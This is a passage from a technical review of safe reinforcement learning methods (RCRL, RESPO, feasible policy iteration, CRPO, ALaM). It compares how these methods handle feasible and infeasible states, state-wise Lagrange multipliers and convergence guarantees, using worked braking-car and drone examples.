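Even when an agent knows which states are feasible, it still needs an objective for each kind of state. There is little dispute that in feasible states it should earn reward and never violate the constraint. In infeasible states it should keep the harm small, but that can mean several things, and the agent's behavior depends on which meaning is chosen.

### The RCRL objective

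Yu and colleagues call their method reachability constrained reinforcement learning, or RCRL. Let $\mathcal S_f$ be the set of feasible states and $\mathcal S_0$ the set of states in which an episode can start. RCRL looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_0}\Big[V_r^\pi(s)\,\mathbb 1\{s\in\mathcal S_f\}-V_h^\pi(s)\,\mathbb 1\{s\notin\mathcal S_f\}\Big]$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad V_h^\pi(s)\le 0\ \text{ for all } s\in\mathcal S_f\cap\mathcal S_0 .$$

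The symbol $\mathbb 1$ equals 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise, so each starting state contributes only one of the two terms. A feasible state contributes its return, while an infeasible state contributes $-V_h$, which depends only on the worst future violation. The constraint requires that the policy never cause a violation when it starts from a feasible state.

The constraint is still necessary because the split depends only on where the episode starts. A car that starts 30 meters from the wall at 20 m/s is in a feasible state, so it contributes its return to the objective, whatever happens later. If the reward is minus the square of the deceleration, the highest return comes from never braking, and the car hits the wall at full speed without any penalty. The constraint rules this policy out. It must apply only to feasible starts, because if it applied to every start,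 a single start at 20 meters would leave the problem without a solution.

The constraint also keeps the two goals from interfering with each other. The policy's action depends only on the state, so without the constraint, its action at 20 meters could affect both the cars that start there and the cars that start at 30 meters and coast. A policy that meets the constraint never takes a car from a feasible start into an infeasible state, because a violation would follow. Its actions in infeasible states therefore don't affect the return from feasible starts, and they can be chosen solely to limit violations. Yu and colleagues rely on this independence in a proof. It also means that nobody has to weight reward against violation, even though the formula adds them. In practice, though, a single neural network chooses the actions for all states, and an update that improves braking at 20 meters can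 worsen the driving at 60, so the relative scale of $r$ and $h$ may matter.

How strict the constraint is depends on the starting states. If they include every feasible state, any policy that meets the constraint has the largest possible feasible set. Yu and colleagues state this as a proposition, but it follows directly from the constraint, and the hard part is finding such a policy. If every episode started 100 meters from the wall, a policy could meet the constraint and still crash from 30 meters at 20 m/s, a state it might never visit. A common remedy, which Yu and colleagues mention, is to draw the starts uniformly from all safe states. This includes every feasible state, but also infeasible ones. For their double integrator, 58 percent of episodes would start in infeasible states, so the goal for those states would apply to them.

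Within the feasible set, the agent can pick whichever allowed action earns the most reward, and it is forced to take the safest action only at the edge of the set. In the braking car example, an action is allowed if the distance left after the time step is at least the new stopping distance. At 20 m/s with half-second steps, the car may coast if it has 35 meters or more, because it will still have the 25 meters it needs to stop. At 30 meters it must brake at 3.8 m/s² or harder, at 27 meters at 6.3 m/s² or harder, and at 25 meters at the full 8 m/s².

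Maximizing reward with this freedom often moves the policy toward the edge of the feasible region, where a small error in the safety value is enough to cause a violation. Yu and colleagues found that RCRL causes more violations early in training because it explores this boundary.

### The worst violation or the sum

*Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gong and colleagues, 2023) proposes RESPO, which replaces $V_h$ with the cost value $V_c$, the discounted sum of the violation sizes $\max(h,0)$. In feasible states, RESPO requires $V_c=0$. Violation sizes are never negative, so $V_c$ is zero exactly when no violation ever occurs, and in theory this is the same requirement as $V_h\le 0$. The two methods differ in infeasible states, where RCRL minimizes the worst violation and RESPO minimizes the discounted sum.

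Suppose one policy leads to a violation of 3 at the first step and none afterward, while another leads to 3 at the first step and 2 at every later step. RCRL ranks them equally because it measures the worst violation, which is 3 for both. RESPO measures the discounted sum of violations, which with $\gamma=0.99$ is 3 for the first policy and 201 for the second, so it ranks the first higher. The two methods can also rank policies in opposite orders. If the violations are 5, 0, 0 under one policy and 3, 3, 3 under another, with none afterward, RCRL ranks the second policy higher because its worst violation is 3 rather than 5, while RESPO ranks the first higher because its discounted sum is 5 rather than 8.9.

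The right ranking depends on how the harm occurs. If a robot arm presses against a person, one hard push may break a bone while three gentle ones cause no injury. If a robot passes through radiation, the total dose matters more. Several methods from 2026 keep RCRL's measure, including Zhang and colleagues' method, Keswani and colleagues' method, and *Safe Score Matching*, which is designed for online training.

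The ties are a bigger problem for RCRL than the disagreements. Imagine a hazard zone in which $h=2$ everywhere. A robot in the zone has $V_h=2$ if it leaves at once and $V_h=2$ if it stays forever, so the objective gives it no reason to leave. The discount of Fisac and colleagues doesn't help, because

$$(1-\gamma)\cdot 2+\gamma\max\{2,\,V_h(s')\}=2$$

for every next state whose value is at most 2. Ganai and colleagues add that this weakens the training signal. If a policy learns to avoid some of its violations but not the worst one, $V_h$ stays the same for every state before the worst moment. A tie need not end badly: the agents in Zheng and colleagues' navigation example did leave the hazard, although that method also minimizes the worst violation. But nothing in the objective ensures it.

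Ganai and colleagues illustrate the problem with the double integrator, the point mass that must stay between $-5$ and $5$. They started both methods in states that were safe but infeasible. RESPO's policy brought the mass back into the feasible set, and RCRL's did not. However, the comparison exaggerates a real defect in RCRL, because Ganai and colleagues set $h$ to 1 for any violation and 0 otherwise, which makes every policy equally good from every infeasible state. With the graded $h$ that Yu and colleagues use, RCRL would at least learn to brake hard, because a mass at $x=4$ with velocity 2 overshoots the limit by 3 under full braking and by 7 under half braking. Policies would tie only at the turning point, where the mass has stopped outside the limit and can stay there or come back without changing its worst violation.

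The RCRL framework can also represent a sum. Yu and colleagues point out that a limit on total consumption becomes a constraint on single states if the state includes the remaining budget. Similarly, if the state included the running total of violations so far, the worst value of that total would be the undiscounted sum.

### Getting back into the feasible set

An agent in an infeasible state cannot reach a feasible one without violating a constraint. If it could, its current state would be feasible too. The agent therefore has to weigh the violations it would incur in reaching a feasible state against those it would incur by remaining in infeasible states.

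Suppose a robot stands in shallow water, which costs 1 per step, and the only way out leads through deep water, which costs 5 once. Leaving would raise the worst violation from 1 to 5, so RCRL keeps the robot in the water forever. For RESPO, staying costs $1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots=1/(1-\gamma)$, and leaving is better if

$$5<\frac{1}{1-\gamma},\qquad\text{that is, if}\quad \gamma>0.8 .$$

At a lower $\gamma$, the future counts for so little that RESPO keeps the robot in the water too. A longer way out requires a higher $\gamma$. If the robot has to wade through deep water for ten steps, $\gamma$ must exceed about 0.978. At 0.99, the value in RESPO's experiments, the robot would accept 22 such steps but not 23. (If the deep water destroyed the robot, RCRL's choice would be the sensible one, unless the cost of 5 were set much higher.)

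Ganai and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose the environment is deterministic, the horizon is infinite, and some policy can reach its own feasible set from a given state in finitely many steps. Then, for every $\gamma$ close enough to 1, the optimal RESPO policy also reaches its feasible set from that state in finitely many steps, at the lowest possible discounted cost.

The proof compares two bounds. If the way back takes $n$ steps and no violation exceeds $H_{\max}$, returning costs at most $H_{\max}(1+\gamma+\dots+\gamma^{n-1})$, which never exceeds $nH_{\max}$. An agent that never returns keeps violating the constraint. If each violation is at least $H_{\min}$ and the next one always comes within $w$ steps, staying out costs at least

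$$H_{\min}\,\frac{\gamma^{w}}{1-\gamma^{w}},$$

which grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. At some point, returning becomes cheaper.

The proof assumes that violations can't become arbitrarily small and that the gaps between them can't become arbitrarily long. Both assumptions hold for a fixed deterministic policy in a world with finitely many states, because the agent must eventually repeat a cycle. They can fail when positions and speeds are continuous. For example, an agent could stay just outside the limit, with violations that shrink so fast that their sum stays small. The proposition also doesn't establish how close to 1 is close enough. That depends on the total violation on the way back, which the designer may not know.

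### The test of RESPO with V_h

Ganai and colleagues also tested the choice of measure in an ablation that kept RESPO's estimate of feasibility but put $V_h$ back in place of $V_c$. The reward was generally fairly high, but the total cost was always very large. They attribute the high cost to the weak training signal and the lack of any guarantee that the agent returns to the feasible set.

This is good evidence for $V_c$ if the aim is a low total cost. But $V_c$ measures total cost and $V_h$ doesn't, and the plots show only reward and cost. The version with $V_h$ might have done better on the worst violation, which they don't show. The test also can't show why the version with $V_h$ had a higher cost, because the swap changed both the goal in infeasible states and the constraint in feasible ones. Some of the extra cost may come from violations that the agent could have avoided altogether.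 RESPO also defines $h$ as zero in every safe state, so its $V_h$ lacks the negative values that, in Yu and colleagues' version, indicate how close a safe trajectory comes to a violation. Counting how often each version returned to the feasible set would test the explanation directly.

The opposite experiment kept summed cost but dropped the feasibility estimate and set the budget to zero. The resulting policy caused few violations but earned almost no reward. Separating feasible from infeasible states was therefore useful in these tasks, whichever measure one prefers for infeasible states.

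### Random worlds and ranked constraints

In a random world, RESPO replaces the sharp split with a probability. Let $\phi^*(s)$ be the probability that the safest policy violates the constraint at some point after starting from $s$. The objective becomes

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_0}\Big[V_r^\pi(s)\,\big(1-\phi^*(s)\big)-V_c^\pi(s)\,\phi^*(s)\Big],$$

and the requirement $V_c=0$ gets the weight $1-\phi^*$ as well. A state with a 10 percent risk counts as nine-tenths feasible.

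"Safest" here means lowest expected cost, which isn't always the lowest probability of a violation. Suppose an agent can choose between a guaranteed violation of size 1 and a 10 percent chance of a violation of size 20. The expected costs are 1 and 2, so the safest policy chooses the guaranteed violation. This makes $\phi^*=1$, and the state counts as completely infeasible even though the other option has a 90 percent chance of avoiding any violation.

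The split also allows a designer to rank several constraints. Ganai and colleagues simulated two drones that had to pass through a tunnel one at a time. The top priority was to avoid hitting the wall. The next was to stay more than 0.5 meters apart, and preferably within 0.8 meters so that the drones could communicate. The objective puts one split inside another. Where a drone can't avoid the wall, the objective includes only the wall constraint. Where the drones can avoid the wall but can't keep the minimum distance, the policy keeps them off the wall and reduces the distance violation. The reward and the communication range matter only where the drones can satisfy both the wall and minimum-distance constraints. The trained drones reached their goals without touching the wall, though they temporarily broke the distance rules to get through. Three other methods, including RCRL, added up all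 the constraints with learned weights, and their drones hit the wall.

### Feasible policy iteration

RCRL's formula contains the largest feasible set, which nobody knows before training. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use the feasible set of the current policy instead. They describe it with a *feasibility function* $F^\pi$, which is at most zero exactly in the states from which $\pi$ never violates the constraint. (Unlike in Qin and colleagues' function, low values are good.) Each round of training has three steps:

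1. Estimate the return of the current policy.
2. Estimate $F^\pi$, which gives the policy's feasible set.
3. Update the policy. Inside the set, choose the action with the highest return among those that lead to another state in the set. Outside it, ignore the return and choose the action that makes $F^\pi$ as low as possible.

Suppose the driver of the braking car never brakes at first. Every moving car then eventually hits the wall, so every state in which the car moves is outside the current feasible set. If $F^\pi$ is higher the sooner the crash comes, the first update teaches the driver to brake fully everywhere, except where actions tie. This policy is far too cautious, but its feasible set is already the largest possible. From the second round on, the driver can brake later or more gently wherever the car stays in the set. Some states that are really feasible start outside the set,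 but this does no harm, because lowering $F^\pi$ there brings them in.

Yang and colleagues prove that the feasible set never shrinks from one round to the next, because every state in the set is safe and the new policy moves from each of them to another state in the set, so it never causes a violation from there. They also prove that the largest gap between $F^\pi$ and its best possible value shrinks at least by the factor $\gamma$ per round. One of their feasibility functions, the *constraint decay function*, equals $\gamma^N$ if the first violation comes after $N$ steps, and 0 if there is none. For this function, the bound implies that the value in a feasible state is at most $\gamma^k$ after $k$ rounds, so any violation that the policy still causes from there is at least $k$ steps away.

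The return inside the feasible set also improves and approaches the best return a policy can earn without leaving the initial set. The initial set may be tiny, but the same argument applies from any later round, when the set is larger. All these results assume a deterministic environment with finitely many states and exact estimates, which a neural network does not provide.

The other feasibility function that Yang and colleagues describe is the cost value with a cost of 1 per violating step. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses summed cost, and lists the constraint decay function and the reachability value $V_h$ as common alternatives. Yang and colleagues argue that the choice of function does not affect the policy inside the feasible region, because the update there depends only on which states are in the region and not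 on the values of $F^\pi$. This is right for the final result, once the region has reached its maximum. Before then, different functions can lead to different actions outside the region, so the region can grow along different paths.

The choice of objective matters a great deal outside the feasible set. The table compares three possible futures of an agent in an infeasible state, with $\gamma=0.99$ and no violations after the third step. Lower values are better.

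| Violations | Worst violation | Summed size | Summed 0/1 cost | Constraint decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 0, 0 | 5 | 5.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 8.9 | 2.97 | 1.00 |
| 0, 0, 6 | 6 | 5.9 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

RCRL selects the future with violations of 3, 3, 3, and RESPO selects the one with 5, 0, 0. Both of Yang and colleagues' functions select 0, 0, 6, which has the largest single violation, because they don't account for the size of a violation. A designer who cares about the severity of unavoidable accidents shouldn't use either function unmodified.

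Even inside the set, the equivalence no longer holds once a neural network estimates the function. A network's output is rarely exactly zero, so Yang and colleagues count a state as feasible if the constraint decay function is below 0.1. With $\gamma=0.99$, this means that the first violation is at least 230 steps away. If a policy violates the constraint at every step from step $N$ on, its summed 0/1 cost has a value of $100\cdot 0.99^N$, which falls below 0.1 only if $N$ is at least 688. The same threshold therefore gives a different boundary for each function. The threshold on the constraint decay function did work in practice on four control tasks, where the trained policy had no violations from any feasible start in the test.

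### Switching the goal for the whole policy

Some older methods also alternate between reward and safety, but they switch objectives for the whole policy rather than for individual states. For example, constraint-rectified policy optimization (*CRPO*, Xu, Liang and Lan, 2020) estimates the policy's expected total cost, averaged over the starting states, before each update. If the estimate is at most the budget plus a small tolerance, the update increases the return. Otherwise, it reduces the cost. The designer still has to choose the budget.

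In the earlier example with mixed starting positions, one car in ten can't avoid a crash, so the expected cost can't fall below 0.1. With a budget of 0.05 and a tolerance of 0.01, every accurate cost estimate is over the limit, so the algorithm always updates to reduce the cost and never to improve the return. The cars that could stop in time never learn to drive efficiently, because other cars can't avoid a crash. A budget of 0.15 lets the algorithm improve the return, but it also allows avoidable crashes.

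Xu and colleagues designed CRPO for the problem with a cost budget. It needs no learned penalty weights and can start from a policy that exceeds the budget. They prove that both the shortfall in return and the excess cost shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$ after $T$ updates, so halving the error takes about four times as many updates. But this result applies to the average over starting states, and it assumes that some policy can meet the budget.

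Yang and colleagues have a related objection to constrained policy optimization, which reduces only cost when it finds no update that meets the budget. A randomly initialized policy usually needs many updates to meet the budget, and until then the method learns nothing about reward. With a separate goal for each state, a car that can already stop safely from 60 meters can learn to drive efficiently there while the same policy still crashes from 30 meters.

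## Training one policy online

The largest feasible set is unknown, so feasible policy iteration uses the current policy's feasible set instead. Other methods train a separate safe policy and switch to it near danger. Yu and colleagues train a single policy with a loss that does not include the feasible set.

### A penalty weight for each state

A common way to enforce a constraint is to penalize violations and to let the algorithm adjust the weight of the penalty, the *Lagrange multiplier*, during training. One budget needs one multiplier. RCRL has a separate constraint for every feasible starting state, so it needs a *state-wise multiplier*, a function $\lambda(s)\ge 0$ that gives each state its own weight. The loss is

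$$L(\pi,\lambda)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_0}\big[-V_r^\pi(s)+\lambda(s)\,V_h^\pi(s)\big].$$

Training changes the policy to lower this loss and the multiplier to raise it.

The braking car needs 25 meters to stop from 20 m/s. If it starts at 30 meters and the policy stops it with room left, $V_h$ is negative. A positive multiplier then lowers the loss, so $\lambda$ falls toward zero and only the return matters. If the policy brakes too late and the car crashes, $V_h$ is positive, and $\lambda$ rises until braking late has a higher loss than braking in time, then stops rising. But if the car starts at 20 meters, $V_h$ is positive under every policy, so $\lambda$ keeps rising. The return becomes negligible next to $\lambda V_h$, and the policy with the lowest loss is the one with the smallest worst violation. The multiplier therefore stays finite in feasible states and grows without bound in infeasible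 ones, without anyone labeling the states in advance.

A computer can't work with an infinite weight, so Yu and colleagues cap the multiplier at a large number $\lambda_{\max}$. They prove that the optimal policy approaches the solution of RCRL's original problem as $\lambda_{\max}$ goes to infinity, if each problem has only one optimal policy.

### How high the cap must be

With a finite cap, reward still counts in infeasible states. Suppose that in such a state action A leads to a return of 60 and a safety value of 0.5, while action B leads to a return of 10 and a safety value of 0.3. RCRL's objective requires B, because its worst violation is smaller. The losses are

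$$-60+0.5\lambda\quad\text{for A}\qquad\text{and}\qquad -10+0.3\lambda\quad\text{for B},$$

so B wins only if $0.2\lambda>50$, that is, if $\lambda>250$. With a cap of 100, the trained policy takes A and accepts the worse violation for 50 more units of return.

If the safety values were 0.50 and 0.49, the cap would have to exceed 5,000. In general, it must exceed the largest possible gain in return divided by the smallest difference in safety value. That smallest difference exists in a world with finitely many states. When positions and speeds are continuous, the safety values of two actions can differ by arbitrarily little, so under any finite cap the objective still accepts an extra unit of violation for more than $\lambda_{\max}$ units of return. That may be harmless, since few designers would give up 50 units of return to make a violation 0.001 smaller. But setting the cap requires a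 judgment about how much return to give up for safety, and the number depends on the units of $r$ and $h$. Yu and colleagues list their experimental settings in detail but don't report the cap.

The cap can also cause violations in feasible states. If late braking earns more than $\lambda_{\max}$ units of return per unit of violation, the multiplier reaches the cap before it is large enough to enforce the constraint, and the policy crashes from a state where it could have stopped.

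### The training loop

RCRL trains four networks: a reward critic that estimates the return of an action, a safety critic that estimates $Q_h$, the policy and the multiplier. The loop has four steps:

1. The agent takes an action and records the reward, the value of $h$ and the next state.
2. Both critics move toward targets computed from the next state. The safety critic uses the discounted update of Fisac and colleagues, with the current policy's next action in place of the best one.
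3. The policy changes in the direction that lowers $-Q_r+\lambda Q_h$ at the sampled states.
4. The multiplier changes in the direction that raises the same quantity, so it goes up where $Q_h$ is positive and down where $Q_h$ is negative.

The critics learn fastest, the policy more slowly and the multiplier slowest. The policy update needs accurate critics to move in the right direction, and the multiplier should rise because the policy is unsafe, not because the safety critic is out of date. The theory requires step sizes that shrink over time, with the policy's step vanishing relative to the critics' and the multiplier's vanishing relative to the policy's. Each sequence of step sizes must sum to infinity, so that training can't stall far from a solution, and their squares must have a finite sum, so that the noise dies out.

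Under these conditions, Yu and colleagues prove that training converges with probability one to a locally optimal policy. The proof analyzes each component as if those that update more slowly were fixed. The critics converge to the values of the current policy because their updates are contractions. The policy then converges to a local minimum of the loss for the current multiplier, and the multiplier converges to a local maximum. The proof also assumes finitely many states and actions, episodes of bounded length, networks that change smoothly with their inputs and parameters, and a policy that stays safe when started from any feasible state.

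Real training meets few of these assumptions, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge. Their states are continuous, and the smoothness of neural networks is hard to establish. They aim only to keep the learning rates in the right order, and their settings don't quite do that. In their quadrotor experiment, the critics' rate falls from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-6}$ and the policy's from $2\cdot10^{-5}$ to $10^{-6}$. The ratio of the policy's rate to the critics' rises from 0.2 to 1, when it should shrink toward zero, although the policy updates only a quarter as often. In their Safety-Gym experiments, the two rates are equal throughout. The theorem also assumes a fixed cap, so training converges to the solution of the capped problem, with its exchange rate. I think the theorem supports the design of the loop but doesn't provide a guarantee for any trained policy.

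### What RCRL achieved in 2022

The simulated quadrotor had to stay between altitudes of 0.5 and 1.5 while following a point around a vertical circle of radius 1 centered at height 1. The top and bottom of the circle, which make up two thirds of the path, lie outside these limits, so reward and safety conflict most of the time. The best safe policy follows the circle where it can and runs along the nearest limit elsewhere.

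Over five runs, RCRL learned a policy that had no violations and tracked the circle closely inside the limits. The control barrier function also avoided violations, but it flew purely horizontally and tracked the circle poorly. A method with another hand-designed safety function flew above the upper limit. Two more baselines, one that constrained the expected cost and one that subtracted a fixed penalty from the reward, earned higher returns but broke the limits far too often. Yu and colleagues list only one weight for the penalty, 0.5, so the comparison doesn't show what effect a heavier penalty would have had.

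Training also covered infeasible states, since the starting heights ranged from 0.25 to 1.75 and a third of the starts already violated the limits. The tests, however, used four motionless starts from which the drone could stay safe by hovering. They therefore covered only the objective for feasible states and did not measure how well the policy reduces violations in infeasible ones.

The second set of experiments used Safety-Gym, a collection of simulated tasks in which an agent must reach a goal without touching obstacles. The agents sensed their surroundings with simulated lidar and did not know the exact state of the world. One agent was a four-legged robot with 12 controls. RCRL had the lowest violation rates, and its returns matched or beat those of the other constrained methods. The methods with hand-designed safety functions kept violations near zero, but with fluctuations. These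 results are evidence that a learned safety value can work with many noisy inputs, though they come from a handful of tasks with one kind of constraint.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that RCRL is designed to be safe only after training has converged. The training curves of both experiments show the extra early violations at the boundary of the feasible set. These violations are harmless in a simulator, but a real drone would crash while learning a safe policy, so in practice the method needs a good simulator or some outside protection during training.

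### A probability in place of a sharp boundary

RESPO's objective for random environments weights each state by the probability of a violation, so the algorithm has to learn that probability. Ganai and colleagues call it the *reachability estimation function*. For a policy $\pi$, it satisfies

$$\phi^\pi(s)=\max\big\{\mathbb 1\{h(s)>0\},\;\mathbb{E}\,\phi^\pi(s')\big\}.$$

The probability $\phi^\pi$ is 1 in a violating state, and in any other state it is the average of its values at the possible next states. If a car on a cold road has a 10 percent chance of sliding into a crash at the next step and otherwise stays safe forever, then $\phi^\pi=0.1$.

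This recursion works because the indicator is either 0 or 1, but it fails for a graded $h$. For example, if $h(s)=-1$ and the worst later value is equally likely to be $5$ or $-5$, the worst value over the whole path is $5$ or $-1$, with a mean of 2. The recursion instead gives $\max\{-1,0\}=0$.

The objective needs the violation probability of the safest policy, $\phi^*$. RESPO trains a network $p(s)$ to approximate it, with the target $\max\{\mathbb 1\{h(s)>0\},\gamma p(s')\}$, and then weights the loss by this estimate:

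$$L=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_0}\Big[\big(-V_r^\pi(s)+\lambda V_c^\pi(s)\big)\big(1-p(s)\big)+V_c^\pi(s)\,p(s)\Big].$$

If $p=0$, this is the usual loss with a multiplier. If $p=1$, only the cost value remains, so the reward term vanishes in infeasible states even with a finite multiplier. A single $\lambda$ can therefore work for all states.

$p$ should describe the safest policy, but the data come from the current one. Ganai and colleagues solve this with a fourth learning rate. The critics learn fastest, followed by the policy, then $p$, then $\lambda$. Errors in $p$ should then correct themselves. If $p$ wrongly marks a feasible state as infeasible, the policy minimizes only cost there, so it learns to avoid violations and generates data that lower $p$. If $p$ wrongly marks an infeasible state as feasible, the agent runs into a violation and $p$ rises. Like RCRL's, the convergence theorem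 guarantees convergence to a local optimum under similar assumptions. It also requires a very large multiplier, because the current policy is close to the safest one only when the multiplier is very large.

### The exchange rate comes back

Dividing the loss at a state by $1-p$ shows how RESPO trades reward against cost there:

$$-V_r^\pi(s)+\Big(\lambda+\frac{p(s)}{1-p(s)}\Big)V_c^\pi(s).$$

Ganai and colleagues use this combined weight in their convergence proof. It is the number of units of return that offset one unit of cost, which is $\lambda+1$ at $p=0.5$ and $\lambda+9$ at $p=0.9$. The return stops counting only at $p=1$.

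Even when nothing is random, $p$ can be less than 1 in an infeasible state because the target contains a discount. A certain violation $k$ steps away gives $p=\gamma^k$. With $\gamma=0.99$, the value in RESPO's experiments, the weights are as follows.

| Steps to a certain violation | $p$ | Added weight $p/(1-p)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | reward ignored |
| 1 | 0.99 | 99 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 9.5 |
| 69 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
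| 230 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

Reward drops out of the objective completely only once the violation has begun. If 0.5 and 0.3 are now the cost values of actions A and B, the policy still prefers B only when the weight on cost is above 250. Ten steps before the violation, the probability adds 9.5 to this weight, so $\lambda$ must add the other 240.

The multiplier could in principle be that large. Ganai and colleagues derive a sufficient size:

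$$\lambda_{\max}>\frac{R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)\,\gamma^{T}\,H_\Delta\,P_{\min}},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward per step, $T$ the length of an episode, $H_\Delta$ the smallest difference between two costs and $P_{\min}$ the smallest probability of reaching a state. Even with $R_{\max}=H_\Delta=P_{\min}=1$, $\gamma=0.99$ and episodes of 1,000 steps, the bound is about 2.3 million. With such a weight, the tiniest reduction in cost would outrank any reward in every state with $p<1$. In a random world, where some risk is nearly always present, the agent would hardly do anything useful.

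Another problem is that RESPO's multiplier $\lambda$ can only rise, apart from estimation errors, because it changes in proportion to $V_c(1-p)$ and $V_c$ is never negative. RCRL's multiplier can fall, because its $V_h$ is negative when the policy satisfies the constraint with a margin. If the cost never reaches zero, RESPO's $\lambda$ climbs until it hits the cap or training ends. How the finished policy trades reward against safety then depends on the learning rate and the length of training, neither of which reflects how much safety is worth.

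Weighting by probability therefore brings back an exchange rate between reward and cost. The rate varies by state and favors safety more as danger grows, which is better than one fixed penalty. Any agent that accepts some risk has to make such a trade somehow. But RESPO's designer never sets the rate explicitly, and multiplying all rewards by ten would change it.

### What RESPO achieved in 2023

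Ganai and colleagues compared RESPO with seven constrained methods on six simulated tasks, with five runs per method and nine million steps per run. A car had to reach goals among hazards and fragile objects, and a point agent had to press the right buttons while obstacles moved around it. A ball had to roll quickly without exceeding a speed limit. A drone had to circle within boundaries, with random noise added to its motion. In the other two tasks, a two-legged runner had to avoid going too far to the left, and a robot arm had to stay out of a certain region.

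RESPO earned the highest reward of the constrained methods in most tasks, but when another method earned more, it had several times as many violations. In the button task, for example, RCRL earned slightly more reward with over three times as many violations. RESPO had no violations with the runner and almost none with the ball and the drone. RCRL had high reward and many violations in some tasks, and little reward and few violations in others.

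The comparison with RCRL is less informative than it looks, partly because it scored both methods on total cost, which RESPO minimizes and RCRL does not. Also, if Ganai and colleagues gave RCRL the same constraint function as RESPO, as their definitions suggest, RCRL's $V_h$ could never be negative and its multiplier could never fall. That alone might explain why RCRL became so cautious in some tasks.

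The two-drone test, with its ranked wall and distance rules, needed a larger loss. It has a separate probability estimate for each hard constraint, $p_1$ for the wall and $p_2$ for the minimum distance:

$$\Big[\big(-V_r+\lambda_s(V_s-\chi)+\lambda_2V_2\big)(1-p_2)+V_2p_2+\lambda_1V_1\Big](1-p_1)+V_1p_1 .$$

Here $V_1$, $V_2$ and $V_s$ are the cost values for the wall, the minimum distance and the communication range, and $\chi$ is a budget for $V_s$. The drones broke the minimum-distance rule when one made way for the other, and the communication rule when one waited for its turn. The only evidence is plotted flights in one environment, which show that the ranking can work but don't establish how often it does.

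In the learning-rate experiment, Ganai and colleagues made $p$ learn ten times faster or ten times slower. Either change cut the reward by about half and left violations mostly unchanged. Making $p$ learn 100 times faster or slower brought the reward close to zero. They explain that a fast $p$ describes the current policy rather than the safest one, while a slow $p$ gives $\lambda$ time to grow so large that it outweighs the reward.

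The normal starting learning rates were $3\cdot10^{-4}$ for the policy, $10^{-4}$ for $p$ and $5\cdot10^{-5}$ for the multiplier. To keep the right order, the rate for $p$ must stay between the other two, which are only a factor of six apart, so a RESPO user can easily set it wrong. Every variant in the test lay outside this range, so the experiment supports the claim that the order matters but doesn't show how much the exact value matters within the range.

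### Multipliers that oscillate

State-wise multipliers have a practical weakness that a simple model can explain. Suppose that training can change only one thing at a state, the policy's safety value $x$, and that each unit of $x$ earns $k$ units of return. The loss is $-kx+\lambda x$, and small gradient steps follow the equations

$$\dot x=k-\lambda,\qquad \dot\lambda=x .$$

The solution is $x=0$ and $\lambda=k$, but training that starts anywhere else circles around this point forever. By the time $\lambda$ has reached $k$, the policy is already violating the constraint by a wide margin, so $\lambda$ keeps rising and makes the policy far too cautious. Then $\lambda$ falls too low, and the cycle repeats.

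*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that representing the multiplier with a neural network makes this worse. When training raises the multiplier at a dangerous state, it also raises it at nearby safe states. Once the policy has learned to avoid a hazard, the data contain few states close to it, so the network can lose the penalty that kept the policy away.

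The paper's method, ALaM, changes two things. It adds a quadratic penalty on the violation, with a weight $\rho$. In the simple model, the term $\rho x^2/2$ turns the first equation into $\dot x=k-\lambda-\rho x$, and $-\rho x$ acts as friction. The policy now reacts to a violation at once, without waiting for the multiplier. The other change concerns how the multiplier network learns. A gradient step on the network's weights can change its outputs by quite different amounts from those the theory calls for. ALaM instead computes the desired multiplier,

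$$\lambda_{\text{target}}(s)=\max\{0,\;\lambda(s)+\rho F^\pi(s)\},$$

where $F^\pi$ is a feasibility function, and fits the network to it by ordinary regression.

On eight tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to Safety-Gym, ALaM had the best overall combination of return and cost among the methods compared. A standard multiplier network on the same base algorithm fluctuated strongly. Oscillations also increased when plain gradient steps replaced ALaM's target regression, which is good evidence that the regression helps stabilize training. The learned multipliers made physical sense. As the agent's speed increased, they rose around obstacles, where a faster agent needs more room to brake, and fell inside them, because a faster agent leaves sooner.

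ALaM's convergence theorem is stronger than those of RCRL and RESPO because it guarantees a globally optimal policy, but it assumes that the return is concave in the policy and the feasibility function is convex in it, which is rarely true in reinforcement learning. ALaM also requires safety from every start and has no separate objective for infeasible starts. From an infeasible start, $F^\pi$ is always positive, so the target rises by $\rho F^\pi$ with each update and never converges. The experiments constrained summed cost with a tolerance of 0.1 instead of requiring $V_h\le 0$, so they show that the multipliers can be stable but don't test them in RCRL itself.

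### Starts of unknown feasibility

RCRL guarantees the largest feasible set only if episodes can start anywhere in it. A tiny probability for each start is enough in theory, but a policy learns little about states that rarely occur in training. Training only on the worst starts would not solve this, because those starts are infeasible and the agent would learn nothing about the hard starts from which it could stay safe.

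*Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility Using Reinforcement Learning* (Yu et al., 2026) addresses this with Feasibility-Guided Exploration. If nothing is random, one safe episode proves that its start is feasible for at least the length of that episode, whereas a crash may only mean that the policy is still bad. The method therefore keeps an archive of starts with a safe episode and trains a classifier on a mixture of this archive and fresh episodes.

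Suppose that 90 percent of the mixture comes from the archive and that a certain archived start is equally common in both sources. Even if the current policy always crashes from this start, the ideal classifier gives it a feasibility of 0.9. An infeasible start never has a safe episode in either source, so its ideal value is 0. A real network can get both values wrong.

Training episodes then come from three sources. Some use the original distribution of starts. Others use starts that the classifier has so far labeled infeasible, in case the policy can now survive them. The rest use starts that the policy once survived but now handles badly. In a task with a hopping robot, the hard part was a small gap between two platforms. Midway through training, a third of the episodes started there, and the robot eventually learned to recover from it. The best competing methods sampled the gap much less,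 and the robot still fell through when trained with the one that So and colleagues examined most closely.

Across simulated robot tasks, the method covered over 50 percent more of the difficult starts than the best existing method. Removing the exploratory starts sharply reduced coverage, and removing rehearsal made training unstable. Because the true feasible set is unknown in these tasks, So and colleagues counted a start as feasible if any tested method kept the robot safe from there. The scores therefore exclude starts from which every method failed.

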